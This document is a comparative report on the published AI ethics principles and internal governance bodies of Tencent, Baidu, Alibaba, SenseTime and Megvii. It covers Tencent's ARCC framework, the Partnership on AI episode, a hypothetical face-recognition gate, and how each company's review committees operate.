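# AI ethics and governance at Chinese technology companies: Tencent compared with Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii

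## Which companies are being compared, and why did they start writing AI principles?

AI ethics principles are short public statements of how an organisation means to develop and use artificial intelligence. Since 2018 several large Chinese technology companies have published them, and some have also set up committees to review projects or research units to study AI policy. Of the five companies compared here, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba run consumer platforms with hundreds of millions of users, while SenseTime and Megvii became known for face recognition, which they sold to businesses and public authorities. This report compares the others with Tencent because in 2021 the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank, judged Tencent's principles the most detailed that any Chinese company had developed. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* surveys the whole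 field.

### The five companies

Tencent owns WeChat, the app that most people in China use to send messages and many use to pay for things. It also earns money from video games, advertising and cloud computing. Its large language models are called Hunyuan. Consumers use them in Tencent's apps, and businesses can rent them through its cloud.

Baidu runs China's largest search engine and earns most of its revenue from advertising. In 2018 Partnership on AI, a US-led group on AI ethics, listed Baidu's key AI products as Apollo (an open-source platform for self-driving cars), DuerOS (a voice assistant) and a cloud service for companies. Baidu's chairman, Robin Li, now emphasizes applications of its language model, Ernie 5.0. In *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, Campbell (2026) names two of these applications: digital humans, which are computer-generated presenters,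 and robotaxis, which Baidu is taking abroad.

Alibaba began with online marketplaces and added a large cloud business. Its Qwen models are among the best-known Chinese language models, and in July 2026 Chinese media reported that Qwen would become part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Alibaba earns its income mainly from shoppers, merchants and cloud customers, but it also sells to the state, including its City Brain system, which helps city governments manage traffic.

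SenseTime, which is listed in Hong Kong, has moved away from its origins in face recognition and now puts more of its resources into foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and generative AI. TechNode reported that the company expected a profit of 500 to 700 million yuan for the first half of 2026, after a loss of about 1.49 billion yuan a year earlier.

Megvii has changed the most. Three graduates of Tsinghua University founded it in 2011, and it became known for its face-recognition platform, Face++. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Megvii Technology*, lists payment by face, face unlocking for phones and "smart capture" cameras, with customers in finance, security and the phone industry. Megvii tried twice to go public and failed. Its first application, in Hong Kong, lapsed in February 2020, months after the US government put the company on a trade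 blacklist. Its second, in Shanghai, stalled for years. Sun (2024) reported in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology* that stock-exchange rules kept Yin, a co-founder, from chairing both Megvii and the vehicle maker Lifan, and that Megvii had begun to withdraw its application.

Megvii is still in business, but it is no longer led by the people who wrote its AI principles. An opinion piece of July 2026, 钛媒体's *旷视科技就这么没了* (roughly, "Megvii, gone just like that"), treats the company as finished. It reports that Yin has gone into cars and language models, that the co-founder Tang Wenbin runs a robotics company, and that the old headquarters is nearly deserted. Five days later, however, 环球网's *旷视科技董事长兼CEO赵康：TMF决定物理世界AI场景的纵深* (2026) covered a conference speech by Zhao Kang, Megvii's chairman and chief executive. In August, 新浪财经's *旷视聚焦“物理空间运营”，智能体成为AI应用落地新引擎* (2026)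 described a company that has spun off its driving, robotics and consumer-electronics units and now offers "physical space operation", meaning AI that helps run physical sites as well as watch them. That article is promotional in tone, and its forecast of a first annual profit comes from unnamed insiders.

Two of the five companies, Alibaba and Megvii, are connected. According to 钛媒体, Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group together hold 29.41% of Megvii, the largest outside stake. Megvii also began supplying face recognition to Ant's payment service, Alipay, in 2014, though its sales to the Ant group had shrunk to almost nothing by 2020.

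### A policy institute inside a company

Large Chinese internet companies often have an in-house policy institute, similar to a think tank, that studies law, regulation and the social effects of technology. Its staff publish their work and talk with officials and academics. They can shape what the company says in public without having any power to stop a product.

In 2017 the Tencent Research Institute wrote a book on AI with Tencent's AI Lab and Open Platform and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank of China's industry ministry. According to MERICS, the book contains one of the earliest detailed Chinese discussions of AI safety. Tencent was already working on the subject with a government body before it had its own AI principles, so it is hard to say who was influencing whom.

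The Tencent Research Institute's second contribution was to turn a remark by Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, into a framework. Ma proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, the institute's dean, translated the four words into English, arranged them as "ARCC" (pronounced "ark"), and wrote an explanation of each. In the institute's own presentation, Si compares the framework to Noah's Ark and says that healthy AI development needs an "ethical ark" of its own. Almost everything in the framework that a lawyer or engineer could try to apply, from algorithmic audits to privacy by design, is Si's elaboration. Tencent issued the principles in 2018, and the institute was still publishing explanations of them in April 2020.

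### Why the principles came in 2018 and 2019

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. In it, the council promised a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI", and called for codes of conduct for people who design AI products. The plan gave companies a reason to write principles and some of the wording to use. "Reliable" and "controllable" are two of Ma's four adjectives, and in 2018 Baidu also spoke of ensuring the "safety and controllability" of the technology. According to MERICS, China's leadership wanted industry to take a leading role in regulating itself, while regulators kept the final say. A company that published early could hope to influence later rules.

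The plan cannot fully explain why the companies wrote principles, because MERICS also found that much of their research on AI governance predated the government's greater attention to it. Chinese companies were also watching their American rivals. Microsoft published six AI principles in January 2018, and Google published its own that June, after employees had protested against its work for the US military. There is little direct evidence of imitation. Li announced Baidu's four principles in May 2018, before Google's appeared, and Si's presentation of ARCC mentions neither American company. But the American principles helped make such a document normal for a company with global ambitions.

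Baidu also faced public anger over privacy that spring. According to MERICS, Li told the China Development Forum in Beijing on 26 March 2018 that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and readier to trade it for convenience. The remark drew intense criticism on social media. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) gives a fuller and milder account, in which Li called the security of user information "the lifeline of all internet companies" and said that consumers would often let companies use certain data in exchange for convenience, "under the premise of privacy protection". Baidu's four principles followed two months later. The timing suggests a link, but none of the four headings mentions privacy, so the anger probably explains why Li spoke about ethics more than it explains what Li said.

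Public unease about face recognition grew in 2019, when a visitor to a wildlife park in Hangzhou sued over compulsory face scans and users turned against ZAO, an app that swapped their faces into film clips. Both episodes came too late to have prompted Megvii's principles. A more likely motive was raising money. Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019, hoping to raise between 500 million and 1 billion US dollars, according to The Standard's *Megvii denies giving up on HK but eyeing Star*. Investors had good reason to ask about ethics at a maker of surveillance technology, and the application described an AI Ethics Committee that would oversee the company's principles. Investors were therefore among the principles' first readers, though this does not show that the principles were insincere.

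### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

The wish for foreign partners is easiest to see at Baidu. It joined the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had founded in 2016 to study and share good practice. Dai reported in *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group* that the partnership had more than 70 members by October 2018. Baidu was the first Chinese company to join and the first member from mainland China, though a Hong Kong university already belonged.

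Partnership on AI (2018) announced on 16 October that Baidu had joined. Terah Lyons, the group's executive director, argued that any conversation about the future of AI would be incomplete without China. Ya-Qin Zhang, Baidu's president, wanted to share the company's views and learn from international peers. The Chinese government had named Baidu and three other companies as national AI champions the year before. Arab News' *Search engine Baidu becomes first China firm to join US AI ethics* noted that Baidu joined amid political clashes between China and the United States over AI.

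Baidu left the Partnership on AI in mid-2020. Lyons said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to rejoin in 2021, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal. Cost alone is not a convincing reason, because the fee was small relative to Baidu's 2019 revenue of 15.4 billion dollars. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate of a few hundred thousand dollars for a corporate membership. Outside experts pointed to worsening relations between the US and China, though neither Baidu nor the Partnership gave that as the reason. It is unclear whether Baidu ever rejoined. The Partnership has since admitted Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

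### What the main terms mean

The Chinese word *anquan* recurs in almost every text, and English translations hide part of its meaning. It covers both safety (no accidental harm) and security (protection against attack). In the bilingual announcement of Baidu's entry, the Partnership on AI translated it as "safety" in one sentence. Where the English had "safety and security", the Chinese added a second word, *baozhang* (safeguarding). Under "reliable", Si lists digital security, physical security and "political security", which in Chinese official usage includes the security of Communist Party rule. A company that promises *anquan* AI may mean that a car will brake, that hackers cannot get in, or that the system will not produce politically dangerous content.

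The word *kekong* ("controllable") does not specify who should be in control. In explaining ARCC, Si calls for "effective control by humans" over AI systems. The State Council applied the same word to the development of AI as a whole, so the controller could be the state.

It also helps to keep apart four things that companies tend to mention in one breath:

- A principle is a public statement of intent. Breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own.
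- An ethics committee is a standing body that reviews projects or sets policy. It may be able to block a product or only to advise. Megvii's was to make recommendations to the board.
- A governance research unit studies policy or builds technical safeguards. The Tencent Research Institute belongs here.
- A binding rule comes from a legislature or regulator and has penalties behind it, as with China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

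State guidance lies between the companies' promises and the law. In June 2019, for example, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for "responsible AI" (the 2019 Governance Principles), which set out what officials expect of companies but carry no fines. Si said that ethics "is just the beginning" and described a similar scale for Tencent, from social conventions and self-regulation through standards and regulations to criminal and international law.

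The table lists the early company documents and bodies in order. It does not include Alibaba or SenseTime; in 2021 MERICS singled out Baidu, Tencent and Megvii as the companies that had issued ethics principles.

| Date | Company | Document, body or event |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Tencent | Book on AI by the Tencent Research Institute, two other Tencent units and CAICT |
| May 2018 | Baidu | Robin Li's four principles |
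| 2018 | Tencent | The ARCC principles |
| October 2018 | Baidu | Joins the Partnership on AI |
| By August 2019 | Megvii | AI principles and an AI Ethics Committee |
| April 2020 | Tencent | Research institute's exposition of ARCC as an "ethical framework" |
| Mid-2020 | Baidu | Leaves the Partnership on AI |

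## What do the companies' principles say, and where do they agree?

All five companies want AI to be safe and to benefit people. They differ much more in what they promise people an AI system has misjudged, harmed or watched. Tencent's ARCC promises these people the most, but Tencent's current principles leave out much of the detail that set ARCC apart.

### ARCC, word by word

Jason Si set out Tencent's approach at a conference on internet law on 3 December 2018, according to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). TechNode called it the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles to come out of China, but thought it lacked the detail to convince a reasonable doubter. The fullest statements of ARCC are the Tencent Research Institute's presentation and the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, a 2019 article that adds examples from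 Tencent's products.

Si uses "available" to mean that AI should reach as many people as possible, so that it does not widen the gap between people who have technology and people who lack it. The principle also includes algorithmic fairness and respect for human dignity, rights and freedoms. Si says developers should use data that is "accurate, up-to-date, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative", and should take technical measures to find and remove bias. The article's example is Miying, a Tencent system that screens medical images for signs of cancer and refers high-risk cases to specialists. By 2019 it was working with radiologists in hundreds of local hospitals and had detected hundreds of thousands of such cases. The article includes no error rates or comparison between groups of patients, so the example shows that Miying is widely used but does not show whether it is fair.

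"Reliable" means that a system passes rigorous tests, withstands cyberattacks and has privacy safeguards built in from the start. The example is a self-driving system that Tencent was developing. It was "Level 3", which means that the car drives itself in some conditions but a person must be ready to take over. Before Tencent got a licence to test on public roads in Shenzhen, it drove its cars for more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site, which is a short trial for a system that has to cope with rare events.

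*Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of English slides from the Tencent Research Institute dated April, changes "political" to "social" in Si's phrase "political security". The institute gave no reason for the change in the slides. The change may be smaller than it looks, because MERICS takes "societal security" in the 2019 Governance Principles to mean keeping society stable and putting the Communist Party's idea of collective well-being ahead of individual freedoms.

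Under the "comprehensible" principle, Si asks companies to explain decisions "where appropriate", but does not require them to publish their code and allows them to take their intellectual property into account. The amount of information can vary by audience, since regulators need technical detail while users need something they can understand. Si also says that individuals should know a system's purpose, function, limits and impact, that they should be able to challenge its decisions, and that victims of harm should get relief. None of the other four companies offers an equivalent.

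"Controllable" means that people stay in charge. Developers must ensure that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks and set limits on AI's use, though Si does not specify those limits. According to the April 2020 slides, humans also take responsibility for AI.

The article argues that worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), including the fear of extinction, should not "prevent us from pursuing a better future with new technologies". Developers should instead take precautions against the risks they can foresee. Si's presentation is more cautious in tone. Under the heading "Precautionary principle", it asks developers to ensure that any future AGI or superhuman AI serves humanity's interests. The two positions are compatible, but Tencent doesn't say how to weigh a small chance of extinction against ordinary benefits such as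 better cancer screening, or who should do it.

ARCC is at the lightest end of Tencent's scale of rules, alongside custom. The article's author expects binding laws to follow, and notes that many countries are already writing them for self-driving cars. Criminal law would punish people who use AI maliciously. International law is at the other end of the scale, and the author looks to it to deal with lethal autonomous weapons, citing a proposed United Nations convention. ARCC contains no promise by Tencent not to build such weapons.

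### What Tencent has kept, dropped and added

Tencent used the four words for years. In a July 2020 speech that the Tencent Research Institute (2020) published in full, Si wanted AI to be "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable", which is another English version of the same four. "Usable" is a weaker word than "available", since a product can be usable without reaching everyone. EqualOcean also found the four words in Tencent's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report for 2023.

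In its ESG report for 2025, Tencent (2026) wrote that it had "formalised" its commitment to Responsible AI principles during the year. The current text by Tencent has five points and does not name ARCC:

1. AI should always serve humanity.
2. Tencent keeps improving its management of AI risks, including those to privacy, data security and fairness, and works to prevent misuse.
3. It has a mechanism for finding and handling risks from research through to operation, with "safety red lines".
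4. It tells users what its AI can and cannot do, through explanations or "identifiers" (presumably labels on AI-generated content).
5. It works with others on technical standards and responsible deployment.

Tencent has kept ARCC's principles on privacy, fairness and openness about a system's limits. It has left out human control, the aim of reaching as many people as possible, the right to challenge a decision, relief for victims and any mention of AGI. It has added red lines and principles on preventing misuse and responding to emergencies.

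ARCC describes what AI ought to be like, while most of the five points describe what Tencent does. Outsiders can, in principle, check claims about a company's conduct more easily than aspirations for a technology, but Tencent's claims would be hard to check because it does not list its red lines or describe the mechanism. It also does not say whether the five points replace ARCC or apply alongside it.

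### Robin Li's four principles

Baidu's principles are much shorter than ARCC. Baidu (2023) gave this version in a press release:

- AI should be "safe and controllable", which is the highest principle.
- AI should give people more equal access to technologies and abilities.
- AI should help people learn and grow, and should not surpass or replace them.
- AI should ultimately bring people more freedom and possibilities.

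According to TechNode, Li first presented them on 26 May 2018 at a government data conference in Guizhou. Pan's *What Chinese tech giants told us at Big Data Expo* (2018) covered the same event and supports that date for at least two of the four principles, reporting that Li called safety the "first law" and spoke of more equal access to technology. However, *Baidu* (2025), a case study by the investment firm Federated Hermes, describes the principles as announced in Baidu's ESG report for 2020. Most likely, Li spoke about them in 2018 and Baidu put them in a formal report later, since TechNode noted in June 2019 that Baidu had not yet published any principles.

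According to Pan, Li was talking about self-driving vehicles, which Baidu had promised to deliver in large numbers by the end of July. This helps to explain why safety came first. Two months earlier, Pandaily reported, Li had contrasted the world's alarm over a single Uber accident with its indifference to the 500 people who die in car accidents every day. "Safe" therefore began with a fairly concrete meaning, that the car should not hurt anyone, while "controllable" did not.

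Only Li ranks the principles, putting safety above equal access. Si gives no order for the four parts of ARCC. Li also commits more firmly to not replacing people. In the July 2020 speech, Si agreed that replacement was not AI's ultimate goal but conceded that some types of job would disappear in the short term, perhaps causing structural unemployment.

Li's four principles don't cover privacy, bias, explanation or accountability. In the foreword to Baidu's 2022 ESG report, Li wrote that the company cared about the "fairness and accountability of AI and algorithms", but then restated the same four principles without adding either. Baidu built on these principles in its AI Ethics Measures of August 2024. Federated Hermes met Baidu that year and suggested adding "no-go" areas, uses of AI that carry an unacceptable risk.

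### Megvii, SenseTime and Alibaba

The six principles Megvii (2019) published on 8 July 2019 come closest to ARCC in substance. Under "integrity", Megvii promises to obey the law and adds, "we do not weaponize our technologies". "Human oversight" means that people can oversee an AI system's decisions and intervene if necessary. "Technical robustness and security" calls for extensive testing, careful use and rigorous monitoring. Under "fairness and diversity", developers should minimise bias and make AI available to everyone regardless of age, gender or race. "Accountability" means that outsiders or staff can audit a system, and that someone acknowledges and corrects its errors promptly. "Data and privacy protection" covers the personal information of "end users".

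Five of those six headings closely match the requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group had published three months earlier. The European list also includes transparency. Megvii left that out, so a person whom its software fails to recognise can expect the company to fix the fault but not to explain it.

SenseTime has three principles: sustainability, a human-centric approach and controllable technology. It first published them in a white paper in June 2020 and refined them the next year. SenseTime (2021) says that developers must consider human rights, privacy, inclusiveness and openness before they apply AI, and must share its benefits with everyone. Of the five companies, only SenseTime has sustainability as a heading, and its example is software that helps a power-grid operator forecast demand. Its example of the human-centric approach is a mixed-reality centre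 at an entertainment fair, which has little to do with human rights or privacy.

SenseTime treats "controllable" mainly as a property of the technology. It lists verifiability, certification, "creditability" and responsibility, and gives the example of research into training medical AI without pooling patients' private data. Si and Megvii instead emphasize people who can direct or correct a system.

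A year later SenseTime (2022) arranged AI governance in four levels. A system must first be functional, then reliable (secure and robust), then controllable, and finally trustworthy (able to meet ethical requirements). Three of those terms resemble parts of ARCC, but Si treats dignity and fairness as part of making AI available, while SenseTime puts ethics last. This order makes engineering sense, since an unreliable system can hardly be ethical, but it also makes it easier for a company to finish the technical levels and leave the ethical one for later.

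SenseTime's *Ethical and Responsible AI* also calls for respect for differences between countries in history, culture, and social and economic development. Si calls for respect for cultural diversity too, but lists it alongside human dignity, rights and freedoms. SenseTime's wording leaves more room for a company to apply different standards in different markets.

Alibaba's principles came last, in September 2022, and are the hardest to assess because they are little more than headings. In *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alibaba's news site Alizila, chief technology officer Cheng Li named six: a focus on people; inclusiveness and integrity; safe and reliable technology; privacy protection; trust and accountability; and open cooperation.

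Cheng's examples help explain what Alibaba had in mind. Cheng treats fairness largely as a matter between merchants. An algorithm that ranks products by clicks and sales will favour shops that already sell well, so Alibaba built a section for new products and a model to find promising goods from small sellers. On privacy, Cheng cited a service on Taobao, one of Alibaba's marketplaces, that hides shoppers' phone numbers from merchants and couriers. These measures address real problems in online shopping in practical ways, but they offer little guidance on the systems Alibaba sells to cities.

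### Shared themes and missing ones

The table covers only the companies' principles, not separate policies or later rules. "Named" means the company lists a theme without explaining it, and a dash means the theme is absent.

| Theme | Tencent: ARCC | Tencent: current | Baidu: Li's four | Alibaba | SenseTime | Megvii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | Well-being, dignity | AI serves humanity | Growth, freedom | Named | AI augments people | Good of society |
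| Control | People in charge | — | Highest principle | — | Verifiable technology | People can intervene |
| Safety | Testing, defence against attack | Red lines, emergency response | Highest principle | Named | Named | Testing, monitoring |
| Privacy | Privacy by design | Part of risk management | — | Named | To consider before use | Strict protection for end users |
| Fairness | Representative data, removal of bias | Part of risk management | — | — | Named | Less bias |
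| Explanation | Reasons for decisions | Limits of the system | — | — | — | — |
| Accountability | Challenge and relief | — | — | Named | Named | Audit, correction of errors |
| Access | As many people as possible | — | More equal access | Named | Benefits for everyone | Available to all |
| Forbidden uses | A boundary, not drawn | Red lines, not listed | — | — | — | No weapons |

Human benefit and safety appear in every column, and they are the easiest themes to agree on because no company would publish the opposite. Control appears in four of the six columns, and the 2019 Governance Principles also call for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" in DigiChina's *Translation*. But Megvii and SenseTime use the word for different requirements, and a system could meet either one without meeting the other. Megvii wants people to be able to intervene in a decision, while SenseTime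 wants technology that someone can verify.

Only Tencent promises explanations, and Megvii is alone in ruling out a specific use, weaponization, although it does not define "weaponize". The Baidu column has the widest gaps, which are in the themes that protect individuals.

### An illustration: a face-recognition gate at a housing estate

Suppose the manager of a housing estate replaces key cards with a camera that compares each face with a database of residents. The gate repeatedly fails to open for one elderly resident, and another resident does not want to be scanned. Later, the police ask for the entry records, and the manager asks the supplier for a feature that flags people from a particular ethnic group.

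The case is hypothetical, but similar products exist. In the July 2020 speech, Si described how Tencent's image recognition had helped housing communities spot people without masks and flag cars with number plates from Hubei, the province where the COVID-19 outbreak began. Residents may well object to such systems. MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which more than 70 percent of respondents were worried about privacy as face recognition spread. Chinese law also governs these gates, but the illustration covers only what each company's principles would settle if that company were the supplier.

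All of the companies' principles would permit the gate. ARCC is the strictest, because it requires the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks. Si and Megvii would both require thorough testing first. SenseTime would only have to consider human rights and privacy first. Alibaba would have to protect privacy, but its principles don't specify how. Li's highest principle would presumably require the gate to open in a fire.

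The elderly resident does best under ARCC, which would require Tencent to use data that represents older faces, explain the refusal where appropriate, and give the resident a way to challenge it and get relief. Under its current principles, Tencent would treat the problem as a fairness risk and explain the system's limits, but the resident would have no right to challenge the result. Megvii would have to correct the fault, and a guard could let the resident in meanwhile. Alibaba and SenseTime accept responsibility only in general terms. Among Li's four principles for Baidu, "controllable" might imply that a guard can override the gate, but "equal access" refers to technology, not buildings.

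No company guarantees another way in for a resident who refuses a scan. Si lists "user choice" among several forms of public engagement, which suggests an alternative but does not require one. ARCC also includes "informational self-determination", a term that in data-protection law usually means a person's power to decide what happens to their data, but Si reduces it to a right to know. Megvii protects the data of "end users", and it is unclear whether that means the residents or the manager who bought the gate. Tencent's current promise to inform "users" is unclear in the same way. Li's principle of more freedom could be used to argue for or against scanning, since one resident may value walking in with full hands and another may value not being scanned.

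No company's principles settle whether it should grant the police request for records. Under ARCC, "political security" might be a reason to hand them over, while the duty to prevent data abuse might be a reason to refuse.

ARCC gives the clearest ground for refusing the ethnic flag, because Si includes non-discrimination among the rights that developers must respect. Tencent's current rule against misuse would apply if Tencent regarded the flag as misuse, and SenseTime would have to consider human rights. Alibaba's "integrity" and Li's four principles are too general to settle it. Megvii's fairness principle deals with biased results and unequal availability, so software that sorted people by ethnicity with equal accuracy for every group could comply with it. TechNode drew the relevant distinction in 2019, between verifying who someone is and working out which group they belong to in order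 to profile them. Megvii's promise about weapons would require it to refuse the order if Megvii understood the word as MERICS does when it writes that the Chinese government "weaponizes AI against specific ethnic groups".

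## Who applies the principles inside each company, and is there evidence that they do?

These principles are so general that whoever applies them has to make the hard decisions, such as whether a customer's request counts as misuse at Tencent or what counts as a weapon at Megvii. All five companies have named a body to handle such questions, and SenseTime describes the fullest procedure. Evidence that any of these bodies has stopped a product is much harder to find.

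### Tencent's institute and its technical committee

The Tencent Research Institute only studies and advises. According to Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026), an AI Technical Committee within the group's Technical Committee is responsible for assessing AI projects. Its members are the technical leads for AI from Tencent's business groups. They coordinate work across departments, provide "security assessments and governance" for AI projects, and oversee working groups on evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms.

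The people who assess Tencent's AI therefore come from the groups that build it. They probably understand the systems better than outsiders would, but they have an interest in releasing them. Tencent mentions no outside members. In a separate review before launch, technical, security, operational and legal staff check a model's safety and compliance. After launch, Tencent uses automated monitoring and manual sampling to track accuracy, stability and fairness. In 2025 it also introduced standard protocols for developing, testing and deploying models.

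Tencent uses AI in more than 700 product use cases, but its account of AI governance doesn't include the number of reviews these reviewers have done or the results. Tencent requires its security teams to contain an intrusion within 30 minutes and deal with a critical vulnerability within two hours, but it sets no comparable deadline for correcting a biased model.

The reporting line from the AI Technical Committee to the board is also unclear. The board's Corporate Governance Committee oversees environmental, social and governance matters and meets twice a year with the working group that manages them. The working group has five special committees on subjects such as privacy, biodiversity and supply chains, but none on AI. In 2025 Tencent also created a group-level committee to protect personal information, so responsibility for privacy is now clearer than responsibility for fairness or explainability.

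Tencent Cloud has outside certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which indicates that the cloud business has a documented system for handling AI risks. The certification does not cover the whole group or test how any particular model behaves.

### Alibaba's laboratory, policy centre and committee

Alibaba divides the work among three kinds of unit. The first builds technical safeguards. On 13 July 2021 the company announced an Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory (AAIG). It had 120 researchers working on more than 200 AI applications inside and outside Alibaba, according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*. They studied fairness, interpretability (how a model reaches its results) and adversarial learning, which helps models withstand inputs designed to fool them. A month earlier, the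 laboratory and Tsinghua University had released a platform for testing attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

AAIG was a serious investment, and its staff worked on actual applications. But the figures date from its launch and measure effort, not whether product teams had to accept its advice.

The AI Governance Center at AliResearch, Alibaba's policy institute, is the closest equivalent to the Tencent Research Institute. The center's director, Fu Hongyu, has written reports on generative AI and on AI security as a global public good. Fu is also head researcher of Alibaba's ethics committee, according to a biography from the University of Hong Kong. Tencent describes no similar link between its institute and its AI Technical Committee. Fu's dual role could mean that policy research informs the ethics committee's decisions, or that the committee mainly does research.

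Alibaba set up its Technology Ethics Committee in September 2022. Cheng Li, then chief technology officer and the committee's first head, told Alizila that it "aims to become a gatekeeper for tech innovation". Seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy joined members of Alibaba's research division, its legal and compliance teams, and others. They were to design and carry out a framework of rules and accountability covering areas such as algorithms and privacy. The outside experts could bring some independence, but Cheng was in charge of the technology that the committee might have to block.

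It is unclear how the committee fits into Alibaba today. Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive, said in 2026 that Alibaba had set up an ethics committee for large language models "from the outset" and invited experts from different fields, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Zhou may have meant the 2022 committee or a separate one. Alibaba's current governance page, *Business integrity*, lists technology ethics as a topic and names two board committees that oversee business integrity, one for compliance and risk and one for sustainability. It doesn't explain how an ethical objection to a product would reach either of them.

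### Baidu's committee and the investor that kept asking

Baidu adopted its principles five years before it set up a technology ethics committee. It formed the committee in October 2023 and announced it with its third-quarter results, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee*. Baidu said the committee would "guide the practices of technology professionals", which sounds more like advising engineers than controlling products.

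EOS, the part of Federated Hermes that presses companies to change on behalf of investors, gives the most detailed account of what led up to Baidu's written rules. In 2019 its staff attended a self-driving trial at Baidu's headquarters, raised ethical concerns and asked the company to publish AI principles. Robin Li had already announced four in a speech, so EOS presumably wanted something more formal.

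EOS wrote to Baidu's chair and chief executive in 2020. Baidu replied with details of how it blocked harmful content, trained customers to use AI, collected feedback and reduced algorithmic bias, though it had not yet published rules for these practices. EOS offered to meet in 2022 and asked again in 2023. It welcomed the new committee that year but wrote that comprehensive principles would reassure investors further.

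The AI Ethics Measures of August 2024 came five years after the first request. They add oversight by the ethics committee, continuing training in AI, work on industry standards and engagement with stakeholders to Li's four principles. EOS thought they covered many of the points it expected. The "no-go" uses that EOS suggested would make the committee's job easier, because it would not have to debate the worst cases each time.

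EOS's persistence may have helped, but the sequence of events can't prove it, and EOS has an interest in presenting its work as a success. EOS's case study also gives reason to be cautious about Baidu's assurances. In 2020 Baidu reaffirmed its "active participation" in the Partnership on AI and cited work with partners on fairness, but it left the Partnership that same year.

### SenseTime's three-stage review

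SenseTime set up its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020, before it published its principles. SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance* describes the committee as the main body responsible for ethics. Its internal members are senior leaders from relevant departments. External members come from universities, technology companies or think tanks, and either the board or at least two internal members must nominate them. A secretariat handles daily business, an executive working group supports it across departments, and an advisory group provides expertise. One of the committee's core duties is to advance ethics reviews of the company's product lines, covering algorithms, data and social impact.

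The company revised the committee's charter in 2024. In SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024*, it describes a review in three stages:

1. When a project starts, reviewers identify its ethical risks, grade them and set requirements for controlling them.
2. Before release, they check that the product team has met those requirements.
3. After launch, SenseTime regularly visits customers or consumers to confirm that the product has not caused ethical problems.

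In the earlier example of a face-recognition gate, someone should ask at the first stage whether the software recognises elderly residents as well as young ones, and check at the second whether the engineers fixed the problem. The third stage is weaker because SenseTime's customer would probably be the estate manager, and a visit to the manager might not reveal that a resident keeps getting locked out. However, SenseTime also has a feedback channel on its website.

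SenseTime hired an outside auditor in 2024 to examine its governance system, review platform, review standards and reviewed projects. This is stronger evidence than a company's own description, because an auditor who looks at individual projects can find out whether staff follow the procedure. But SenseTime doesn't give the auditor's findings and says only that it will use them to improve the process. Its account of the process also omits how many projects reviewers examined, changed or refused, though it gives other figures, such as the 34 AI ethics standards it had helped write by the end of 2024.

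SenseTime's other publications include white papers on the ethics of foundation models and an *AI Ethics and Governance Handbook 2025*, which covers its governance system and practical cases. According to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*, Xue Lan, an independent director, chairs the board's Corporate Governance Committee. MERICS described Xue in 2021 as director of Tsinghua University's institute for global AI governance. SenseTime's board therefore includes someone able to question the ethics committee, though the company doesn't say in its description of the committee whom the committee reports to.

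### Megvii's missing member

Megvii wrote in its 2019 listing application that its AI Ethics Committee would brief the board on its decisions and recommendations, and that employees could "raise concerns confidentially" with the committee about possible improprieties, irresponsible acts or violations (Dai, *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*). The application listed eight core principles, two more than Megvii had published in July. Yin Qi, then chief executive, called them "real policies, not mere words".

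Megvii's whistleblowing procedure was potentially the most useful part. In the first half of 2019, more than 1,100 corporate customers sent the company about 2.4 million requests a day to verify identities by face. A committee could not monitor all of these requests itself and would have depended on employees to report customers who misused the technology.

However, MERICS found that one of the committee's listed foreign members said he had never joined, and that it was unclear whether the committee had changed anything. His statement does not prove that the committee never met, and there may have been a misunderstanding over an invitation. But a list of members is easy for a company to get right, and investors had reason to rely on it.

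It is unclear whether the committee continued after Megvii's founders left its leadership. Tencent and SenseTime prepare their annual reports on these subjects under the Hong Kong stock exchange's reporting rules. Megvii never completed a listing, so it had no such duty, and its silence is weaker evidence of inaction than silence from Tencent would be.

### Who could stop a product?

The table compares the main body at each company. A dash means that the accounts described above leave the point open.

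| Company | Body | Formed | Members | Reports to | Role in product decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | AI Technical Committee | — | Technical leads from business groups | Group Technical Committee | Assesses AI projects |
| Alibaba | Technology Ethics Committee | September 2022 | Executives, staff and seven outside experts | — | Aims to be a "gatekeeper" |
| Baidu | Technology ethics committee | October 2023 | — | — | Guides technical staff and oversees the Ethics Measures |
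| SenseTime | AI Ethics and Governance Committee | January 2020 | Senior leaders and outside experts | — | Advances reviews of product lines |
| Megvii | AI Ethics Committee | By August 2019 | Included listed foreign members | Board | Makes recommendations |

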